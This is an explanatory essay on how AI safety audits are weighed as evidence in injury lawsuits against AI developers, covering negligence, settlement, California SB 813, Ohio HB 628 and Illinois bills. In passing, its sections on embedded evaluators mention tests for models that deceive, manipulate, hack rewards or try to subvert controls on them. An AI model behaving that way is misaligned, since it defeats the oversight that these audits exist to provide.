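# How Using Safety Audits as Evidence in AI Lawsuits Affects Developers' Incentives

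## Safety audits and what an injured person must prove

In an AI safety audit, someone outside the developer examines an AI system, or the developer's safety practices, against a stated standard. A tort suit is a civil lawsuit in which an injured person, the plaintiff, seeks money from whoever caused the injury, the defendant. When someone sues an AI developer, the developer may offer an earlier audit as evidence that it took care, which is defensive use. The plaintiff may offer the audit's findings, or the lack of any audit, as evidence that it did not, which is adverse use. Legislators have begun to set how much such evidence should count. California's SB 813, a law of September 2026, makes certain audits "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit. How much the evidence counts affects what a developer gains from paying for an audit and what it gains from being safe.

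### One injury, two legal claims

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a general-purpose AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it answers yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and a week later she is in hospital with a stomach haemorrhage.

Her most obvious claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that results in injury. She must prove four elements. The first is duty, a legal obligation on the developer to take care towards people like her. Manufacturers of physical goods routinely owe this duty to foreseeable users. The law is less settled for the text a general-purpose model produces, and the developer will argue that it never offered medical advice. The second element is breach, meaning conduct below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable firm in the developer's position. A wrong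 answer from the model is not enough to prove breach. The jury has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested drug questions more thoroughly, trained the model to refer them to a pharmacist, or acted on earlier complaints.

Causation is often the hardest element to prove. She must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the bleed, and that a bleed is the sort of harm that made the carelessness dangerous. If she would have taken the ibuprofen whatever the assistant told her, or if a patient in her condition might well have bled anyway, she can lose even though the developer was plainly careless. Damage is easy to prove here because she has hospital bills, lost wages and pain.

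The plaintiff must prove all four elements on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of just over 50%. If the jury finds the evidence on any element evenly balanced, she loses. The developer need not prove that it was careful, although in practice it will try. The plaintiff's burden is hard to meet because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on technology policy, notes that people harmed by AI may never sue because it is hard to prove, or even recognize, that a system caused the harm. The agency expected audits and similar disclosures to help such people trace causes, and to help defendants by showing which processes are defensible.

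Her other route is a product defect claim. American courts judge these claims mainly by the product and less by the manufacturer's conduct, so a careful manufacturer can still be liable. A product may be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the design is unreasonably dangerous, or because it lacked an adequate warning. A design claim is the natural one for an AI model, since every user gets the same model. Many states then require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. But in California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

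Courts have not settled whether an assistant's answer is a "product". In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, but only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The complaint of the woman with the haemorrhage would be harder to bring as a product claim because it is about the content of an answer. She would have a stronger claim if she challenged how the developer built the assistant to handle medical questions.

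### Settlement on a forecast

Few such suits reach a verdict. Judges dismiss some, and the parties settle most of the serious ones, because a trial costs both sides money and both can estimate how it would end. If the plaintiff has a probability *p* of winning an award of *D*, and a trial would cost each side *c*, she is better off accepting any offer above *pD* − *c*, and the developer is better off paying any sum below *pD* + *c*. With a 40% chance of winning $2 million and trial costs of $200,000 a side, both are better off with any settlement between $600,000 and $1 million than with a trial.

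Suppose the developer then produces a favourable audit, and the lawyers on both sides lower their estimate of her chances to 25%. The settlement range drops to between $300,000 and $700,000. If the parties split the difference, the audit saves the developer $300,000 without any juror reading it. A damaging audit that raised the estimate to 60% would instead move the range to between $1 million and $1.4 million. An audit's legal value therefore depends largely on whether lawyers expect a judge to admit it and a jury to believe it.

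The two sides cannot settle when the plaintiff's estimate of her chances exceeds the developer's by so much that the difference, multiplied by *D*, is greater than the combined cost of trial. In this example, that happens when the difference is more than 20 percentage points. An audit tends to close the gap if both sides have read it, but can keep it open if only the developer has. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, is therefore important.

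### What an audit can show about the injury

People use the word "audit" for quite different exercises, and each bears on a different part of the woman's case.

An audit of a model's behaviour tests what the system does. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, audited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by running it on a standard set of software tasks. METR had access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working it writes out before answering (METR, 2026). A similar audit could put thousands of drug questions to an assistant. A high error rate would help the woman prove that the danger was foreseeable, while the developer could use a low one to argue that it had done enough.

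Neither would settle what happened to her. If the model answers 99.9% of such questions correctly and users ask it a million a month, it still gives a thousand wrong answers a month, so a model with an excellent score could still have injured her. The version she used may also differ from the one the auditor tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of assessment may mislead in some respects within days or weeks, as developers change the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

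An audit of internal controls examines how the developer works, including who reads incident reports, what must happen before a release, and whether the tests catch what they should. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project close to this type, in which the nonprofit's staff review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded). Evidence about controls is central to a negligence claim, because breach depends on the developer's conduct. It matters much less in a product defect claim, because a careful process can still produce a defect. Good general controls also don't establish that anyone applied them to questions about warfarin.

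A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed a law or its own published policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A finding like that can embarrass a developer in court, but it would not prove negligence by itself, since a firm may promise more than reasonable care requires. A clean result is only as useful as the law or policy used in the audit. If the policy covers catastrophes but not medical answers, full compliance gives a jury almost no help in a case about a stomach haemorrhage.

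### Who audits frontier developers, and on what terms

As of late 2026, a handful of organisations audit the leading developers under agreements that each company negotiates for itself. The current arrangements date from September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge but rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. This is correct as far as it goes, since METR works at Anthropic's invitation and lacks a bank supervisor's statutory authority.

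Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but the company can require redactions. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies supply access and computing tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

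METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research illustrates what redaction can mean in practice. The team worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to list what it could not discuss. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) refused on Anthropic's behalf, conceding that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026, *METR's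 Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

A plaintiff may be better able to get the full audit report than a parliamentarian who asks for it by letter. Redaction rights govern what the auditor publishes, but they do not in themselves stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over the full report in discovery, unless some privilege protects it. The court can limit who may read the report.

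OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's stay is the longest of those with published terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the disclosure terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the point or Apollo can establish it independently. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers could question the same employees under oath.

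METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and it makes Goodfire's work a borderline case of an audit.

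Transluce has six weeks from early December, with no payment beyond computing costs and facilities. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. After an injury, a plaintiff could use the delivery of the report to show that the people in charge knew of a problem, which the parties may not have had in mind. OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Anyone hurt during that time can also say that the developer already knew of the problem.

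In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

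The more serious limit for the woman on warfarin is the audits' subject matter. OpenAI says its initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's published work at Anthropic concerns the automation of research. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and patients were harmed, these audits might be central to the case. In a lawsuit over an ordinary bad answer to a member of the public, they would help neither side much.

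### How much audits differ in depth

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can assess mainly the properties of one system. Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for frontier developers, meaning those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risk across the whole organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

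METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the description of level 1. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. The embedded teams have moved towards level 2 in access but hardly in breadth, since each examines a few questions rather than the organisation as a whole. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so their own employers' audits would be graded on the scale. The scale is still useful to a court, because every audit now possible relies to some degree on trust in the company being examined, and a jury told only that a developer "passed an audit" cannot tell how much.

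Safety audits of AI systems often have no set standard for a developer to pass. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Much of the embedded work is therefore closer to investigation than to a strict audit, which checks against a stated standard. Investigation may be the better way to discover something new, but it does not give a court a standard for deciding whether a developer took adequate care.

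### Four responses

A developer that expects audits to count in court can react in four ways. It can invest in safety, because fewer injuries mean fewer lawsuits and careful firms should earn better reports. It can turn to checkbox auditing, doing work that satisfies the audit but does little to reduce harm. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, warned the NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies seek external audits with the ulterior motive of evading liability. The developer can also go auditor shopping, choosing, replacing or paying auditors to get a favourable report. Or it can decide not to look for problems, reasoning that a plaintiff cannot demand in discovery a finding that nobody made.

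## How much weight new AI laws give to an audit

What a developer gains from each of these responses depends on how much an audit counts in court. Since early 2025, legislators in California, Ohio and Illinois have proposed very different rules on this, and successive drafts of California's SB 813 took four different approaches.

### From no weight to full protection

At one extreme, the judge excludes the audit, and neither the developer nor the plaintiff can use it as evidence. None of the three states' bills does this, but a privilege could have the same effect, and a judge could also exclude the audit if they thought it would confuse jurors more than help them.

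If the judge admits the audit as ordinary evidence, jurors decide how much weight to give it, and the plaintiff's burden of proof stays the same. She can challenge the audit by showing that the auditor was careless or examined something that had little to do with her injury.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court accepts unless the other side offers enough evidence against it. Its strength depends on what the court presumes and how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption. The court may presume only that the developer took care, or that the developer isn't liable at all. In a weak version, any credible evidence to the contrary removes the presumption, and the trial goes on as if it had never existed. In a strong version, the plaintiff has to meet a higher standard of proof than usual.

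An affirmative defence defeats a claim if the defendant proves a certain fact, even when the plaintiff's case is otherwise good. If that fact is that an approved auditor had certified the model, the developer needs little more than a copy of the certificate, and the jury never has to decide whether the developer was careful. Immunity removes liability for a whole class of harm, and a judge can often dismiss the claim before discovery begins. When certification is the only thing the developer has to prove, the two have nearly the same effect, and people commonly call both "immunity".

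### Four versions of one Californian bill

On 26 March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) to create a scheme for certifying AI. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), the forerunners of today's IVOs. A defendant sued over a personal injury or property damage could raise as an affirmative defence that an MRO had certified the AI system at the time, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

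That defence was available to any defendant, not just the developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, gave the example of a company that installs certified self-driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. This is a fair reading of the bill. Sending out cars with known faults might well be reckless, but the bill made no exception for recklessness.

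McNerney agreed to a weaker rule at that hearing, on 29 April 2025. The court would presume that a developer had used due care if an MRO had certified its system, but "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption" would overcome this. The new rule no longer protected companies that only deployed someone else's AI. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the committee then approved the bill 10–0.

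This was a larger retreat than the change of label suggests. A plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to prove breach, so if she has no evidence of carelessness, she loses with or without a presumption. If she has some, the presumption no longer applies. It therefore had very little effect on the cases that matter, where the plaintiff has evidence and the two sides dispute what it shows. The wording did leave some doubt, because a judge who must "find" evidence contrary to the presumption might weigh that evidence, which is normally the jury's job. The presumption also had no obvious bearing on product defect claims.

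The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption could make trials more complex and encourage people to sue who otherwise would not. The second concern is hard to follow, since the presumption favoured defendants. The committee held the bill over cost concerns in May 2025, and it did not move again that year.

The bill came back without the presumption. LegiScan dates the new version to 5 January 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive drafts, shows the entire liability section struck out. The same amendment turned MROs into IVOs and had a new state commission designate them instead of the attorney general. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a summary for senators before their vote that month, lists no rule about lawsuits. Under the version that stood for the next six months,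 the ordinary law of evidence would have governed audits.

The current clause dates from the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July, lists it among several changes that McNerney had accepted in response to "stakeholder feedback", without naming the stakeholders. That version covered an audit performed "on the system or model" under a standard "published" by the state. Amendments on 24 August deleted "on the system or model" and changed "published" to "identified". The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the bill on 9 September.

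### The clause that California enacted

The clause, now section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code, applies to any action alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. Under the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant to the action "but not conclusive of" it.

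The clause makes an audit relevant, but relevance is a low bar. In California, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact, and judges admit relevant evidence unless another rule excludes it. Even with the clause, a judge may exclude an audit that would mislead the jury, and either side may object that a written report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that its contents are true. Most judges would probably have found a competent audit relevant to a negligence claim without the clause, so the developer gains a shorter argument about admissibility and perhaps a little prestige with the jury. The clause makes the audit relevant to "the action" without specifying an issue, which leaves judges to decide whether it bears on breach, on causation, or on a product claim that does not depend on the developer's care.

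The words "the fact that an audit has been performed" refer to the audit itself, not its findings. A developer with a clean report and one whose auditor found forty serious problems can both prove that fact. Read literally, the clause helps the second developer most, because that developer can truthfully tell jurors that an outsider examined its work under a standard the state had identified, without mentioning the findings. The jury would probably still hear about them. When one side presents part of a document or conversation, California's evidence rules generally allow the other side to bring in the rest on the same subject, and a finding of forty problems is relevant in its own right. But a plaintiff would have to rely on those general rules, because the clause doesn't provide for admitting the findings.

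The clause also refers only to "an audit". Elsewhere the law defines a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law, and an IVO, which is an auditor the state has designated for its expertise. The litigation clause uses neither term. On its face, it covers an audit by a firm that the state never designated, and to which the law's conflict-of-interest criteria would not apply. It might even cover an audit by the developer's own staff. Since the August amendment, the audit also need not have examined the system that injured the plaintiff, so a review of how a company handles incident reports could count in a suit about one wrong answer on drug interactions.

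The most serious gap is that the text no longer specifies how standards are to be "identified". Under the June and July drafts, a state commission would have developed two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety, and published each standard with the laws and types of system it applied to. The August amendments abolished the commission and did not replace this procedure with another way of choosing standards. They gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, whose main task is now to decide who qualifies as an IVO.

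Two passing references to identifying standards remain. When drawing up its IVO criteria, the agency must "identify and consider existing standards", and it must convene working groups to gather views on "the identification of standards". It must publish the requirements and criteria it identifies, but the duty to publish does not mention standards. A court could conclude that an "identified" standard is one that the agency considered, one that appears in its report on the working groups, or only one that it formally adopts. The existing standards that the agency must consider include those published by AI developers. On the widest reading, a developer could hire an auditor to check it against its own safety framework and then invoke the clause. A sensible judge would resist that reading, but the text gives little support for doing so.

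In August, the software trade group BSA made a related complaint that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. Audits may also have no identified standard to follow for up to a year. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to finish its work.

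Three smaller provisions will also matter in court. No one needs an audit to develop or deploy AI in the state. The law does not create liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, so a plaintiff can still offer that failure together with other evidence. The agency must also state prominently that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. If a developer implied that California had approved its model, a plaintiff's lawyer could read that statement to jurors.

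### Ohio's presumption against liability

Ohio's bill would offer the legal protection for voluntary verification that California dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license IVOs, developers could choose to have their systems verified, and a verified system would carry "a rebuttable presumption against liability". The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists three committee hearings in March 2026 and, as of September, no vote. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year, when the current session ends.

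The presumption applies only if the system was verified by an IVO at the time of the injury, and the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. If the licence covers only one market segment, the system must belong to that segment. The attorney general must list the risks "expressly and specifically" in each licence. If an IVO had verified an AI assistant only for the risk of use by hackers, the presumption would not apply in the suit over the stomach haemorrhage.

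These limits make the description of a risk important. The haemorrhage falls within a licence that covers "inaccurate medical information" but not one that covers "harm to users in a mental health crisis". Developers will prefer broad descriptions and plaintiffs narrow ones, and in many cases the lawyers would first argue over which risk caused the injury.

Once the presumption applies, it is very hard to remove. The plaintiff must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, which Ohio's courts describe as enough to produce a firm belief or conviction. The first is that the defendant did something on a fixed list, which Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, sets out for legislators:

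- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtaining the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- failing to keep to what it had told the IVO;
- failing to meet a condition on which the verification expressly depended;
- failing to disclose newly identified risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, or other information the IVO required;
- failing to carry out corrective action that the IVO had prescribed.

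The plaintiff must then prove that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause the law considers close enough to count.

Ordinary negligence is not on the list of grounds for rebutting the presumption. Suppose a jury is certain that a reasonable developer would have tested drug questions more thoroughly and that the extra testing would have prevented the bleed. The woman still loses if the developer was candid with its IVO, kept its promises and did whatever the IVO asked. For an honest but careless developer, the presumption is rebuttable only in name and works much like the affirmative defence that California abandoned. It is somewhat weaker because recklessness defeats it, and a broken promise that caused the injury can too, even if the developer broke it innocently.

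The Ohio bill would therefore often shift the main question at trial from how the developer treated the people who use its product, as in a negligence case, to how it treated its auditor. The plaintiff would need the correspondence between the developer and the auditor, and the IVO's file would become the most valuable evidence she could obtain in discovery.

The IVO would also have a stake in the case if it testified. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke its licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general could first give it a chance to fix the problem. This gives an IVO a good reason to be strict before an accident, but also a reason to testify afterwards that the system did not cause the injury. The bill's requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry does not remove this interest,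 because the IVO would be protecting its own licence.

### Illinois's immunity bill and its audit bill

Two Illinois bills separate liability protection from audits. SB 3444 would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety, security and transparency documents and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill did not require anyone outside the company to check whether the documents were true or the precautions adequate, so a developer could qualify with a poor safety plan if it described the plan honestly.

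The bill also perversely protected developers only when the harm was enormous. A developer who carelessly injured one person would face an ordinary negligence suit, but one who carelessly killed a hundred might not. The public has the most reason to want extra care in preventing catastrophes, though the usual argument for limiting liability is that firms need predictable costs, and catastrophic judgments are the least predictable.

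OpenAI supported SB 3444 but later withdrew its support. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly backed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which the legislature had passed and sent to Governor JB Pritzker, who had signalled that he would sign it. SB 315 requires audits but offers no certificate in exchange. Developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act, including whether they follow their own published plans for managing catastrophic risk.

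Under SB 315, the auditor's report must describe and explain any material departure from the act's requirements, recommend improvements where appropriate, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. State officials may see the reports, and the public gets a high-level summary. A signed list of the developer's departures from its legal duties would be strong evidence for someone suing after a catastrophe, so a compulsory audit of this sort helps plaintiffs more than it helps the developer's defence. The California committee's account of SB 315 mentions no rule on how much weight these reports carry in civil suits. Unless the act contains one, the ordinary law of evidence applies, and California's clause has roughly the same effect. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also require audits by licensed IVOs.

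### The argument over trading certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection is narrower than that in either California's first draft or Ohio's bill. It would help a developer whose customer used a model to write malicious software, but the claim of the woman who asked an honest question about ibuprofen should survive, because she did not misuse the model.

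Offering legal protection in exchange for an audit makes sense where audits are voluntary. An audit exposes trade secrets, takes up engineers' time and may turn up findings that a plaintiff can later use, so developers need a reason to agree to one. A state can give them that reason by offering legal protection, without spending money. A certificate would also settle in advance whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. Under negligence law, the developer learns this only after someone is hurt, from jurors with no technical training, and the answer may differ between states.

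Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argues that independent specialists can update standards faster than legislators can, according to a summary by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. It compares IVOs to the bodies behind American accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. The LEED example partly weakens this case, because LEED attracts builders without giving them any protection from lawsuits. Fathom also had a stake in the outcome, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become MROs, and the March 2025 draft would have made their certificates extremely valuable.

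Some of the best evidence for the exchange came from an opponent of the bill, the technology trade group TechNet. After the presumption was removed, TechNet objected that the framework lacked "clear incentives". But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the earlier draft, which offered a near-complete defence. The Chamber said it could not tell what terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant. Protection in court was evidently not enough to win over the industry's lobbyists while they were unsure what a certificate would require.

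The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that a special defence is either unnecessary or harmful. If an MRO sets meaningful standards, courts can already take them into account, and a company can argue that it met its duty of care by complying. If the standards are inadequate, injured people should not lose their rights because a company met them. This is persuasive, but it assumes that juries get the answer right. A defence based on a good standard would prevent a jury from wrongly finding a careful developer negligent. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether it is more common and more harmful for a jury to find a careful developer negligent or for an auditor to approve a careless one.

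The committee's staff also objected that certified developers, safe from lawsuits, would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certificate requires. They thought the bill would set "a ceiling" on safety. A company deploying a certified system would even have a reason not to examine it, because ignorance would help it show that it had not caused harm intentionally. And if MROs competed for customers, they would be tempted to lower their standards.

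The bill's text gave supporters a partial reply, because it required MROs to verify "heightened care", a stricter standard than the reasonable care of negligence law. If certified developers really met that standard, victims would lose few deserving claims. But the attorney general had no power to modify an MRO's plan, and each MRO would audit its own independence from the industry, so the state would have relied heavily on a promise of heightened care that it was poorly placed to check.

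In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for moving the law in the opposite direction, toward strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for harms from the most dangerous AI systems. Weil also wants larger damages in cases that came close to a disaster, since a developer could never pay for the disaster itself. On this view, ordinary negligence is already too lenient, because a plaintiff has to identify the precaution the developer should have taken, and outsiders seldom know enough to do so. An audit certificate that ended the case would make the problem worse, because it would reward developers for taking the precautions the auditor had thought of and excuse them from looking for others.

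### One lawsuit under each rule

The case of the woman with the haemorrhage can show how much these differences matter. Suppose the assistant had passed an audit of its medical answers, and the certificate was valid on the day she asked about ibuprofen. In discovery, her lawyers find that the developer's engineers had tested the assistant six months earlier and found unsafe advice in 2% of its answers about combining drugs. The engineers had proposed a cheap change that would refer users who asked about this to a pharmacist. A manager postponed the change until the next release, and nobody told the auditor.

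| Rule | What the developer must show | What the woman must prove to win |
|---|---|---|
| Audit kept out | Nothing | Duty, breach, causation and damage, each on the balance of probabilities |
| California, as enacted | That an audit took place under an "identified" standard | The same four elements, before a jury that may hear about the audit |
| California, May 2025 draft | That an MRO had certified the assistant | The same four elements, with some evidence of carelessness to remove the presumption |
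| Ohio, HB 628 | That an IVO had verified the assistant for this risk | Listed misconduct that caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence, and then the usual four elements |
| California, March 2025 draft | That an MRO had certified the assistant | Intentional misconduct |
| Illinois, SB 3444 | That the harm was "critical" and it had published its safety documents | The usual four elements, since one injury is too small for the immunity to apply |

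If the judge keeps the audit out, the plaintiff's case on breach is strong because the developer knew of the danger and delayed a cheap fix. She still has to persuade the jury that she would have gone to the pharmacist and that the ibuprofen caused the bleed.

Under California's enacted clause, the developer tells the jury about its audit. The plaintiff's lawyer then asks the auditor whether anyone had mentioned the 2% figure. The auditor says no, and it now looks as though the developer passed the audit by withholding its own results. The trial would be almost the same under the May 2025 draft, because the engineers' test is plainly evidence against a presumption of reasonable care. In either case, the plaintiff could also bring a product liability claim for defective design.

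Ohio's list includes failing to disclose a known weakness, so she has a way to rebut the presumption. But she must also leave the jurors with a firm belief that the failure to disclose caused her injury. To do that, she must show that the IVO would have insisted on a fix in time if it had known about the weakness. The main witness on that point is the IVO, whose licence may depend on the answer. She could instead prove that delaying the fix was reckless, and then she would not have to show what the IVO would have done.

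If the developer had instead told the IVO about the 2% figure, and the IVO had considered it acceptable, a California jury could still find the developer negligent, though the IVO's view would help the defence. In Ohio the plaintiff would lose unless she could prove recklessness, which would be difficult because the developer had accepted its auditor's judgment. The March 2025 draft would have ended the case under either set of facts unless she could show that the developer's misconduct was intentional.

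These rules would affect most victims long before a trial, by changing what their claims settle for. In the earlier example, a victim with a $2 million claim and trial costs of $200,000 a side settles for about $800,000 when her chance of winning is 40%. If her lawyers think the audit lowers that chance to 35% under California's clause, the settlement falls to about $700,000. If Ohio's presumption lowers it to 8%, her expected award is $160,000, less than her trial costs, so she cannot credibly threaten to go to court and the developer has little reason to offer her anything.

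The threat is credible only if her chance of winning exceeds the cost of the trial divided by the award, which here is 10%. For a death with a $10 million award and the same costs, the threshold would be 2%. A presumption like Ohio's could therefore end nearly all suits over moderate injuries, including many in which the developer had been careless, while allowing a few over the gravest injuries to continue.

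## How courts treat compliance with safety rules, and when it blocks a lawsuit

American courts were weighing compliance with safety standards long before AI audits existed. They usually treat it much as California's new clause does. A defendant may tell the jury that it followed the rules, but the jury may still find it careless. In a few fields, mostly medical, a regulator's approval can block the lawsuit entirely. Economists have measured some of the ways that blocking these lawsuits affected prices and injuries.

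### Compliance as evidence of care

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Weather broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade already do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. If custom settled the question, an industry could lower its own legal duty by taking few precautions.

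The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It treats following a custom, safety statute or regulation as evidence of care, but jurors may still decide that the defendant should have done more. The rule for product design and warnings is similar.

A regulation is usually a minimum. It applies to a whole class of products, so it can miss a danger peculiar to one of them, and it may be years out of date by the time someone gets hurt. The company also tends to know more about its product than the regulator, and it would have no legal reason to act on that knowledge if compliance automatically protected it from liability. But jurors judge with hindsight and see only the person who was harmed, while a regulator can weigh costs and benefits for everyone beforehand. Admitting compliance as evidence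 lets jurors consider the regulator's judgment without being bound by it.

Courts give more weight to a violation of a safety rule than to compliance with one. In most states, an unexcused violation of a safety statute is negligence in itself if legislators meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident. Under the Restatement, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Violating a voluntary standard doesn't have this effect, so a failed voluntary AI audit gives the plaintiff only some evidence.

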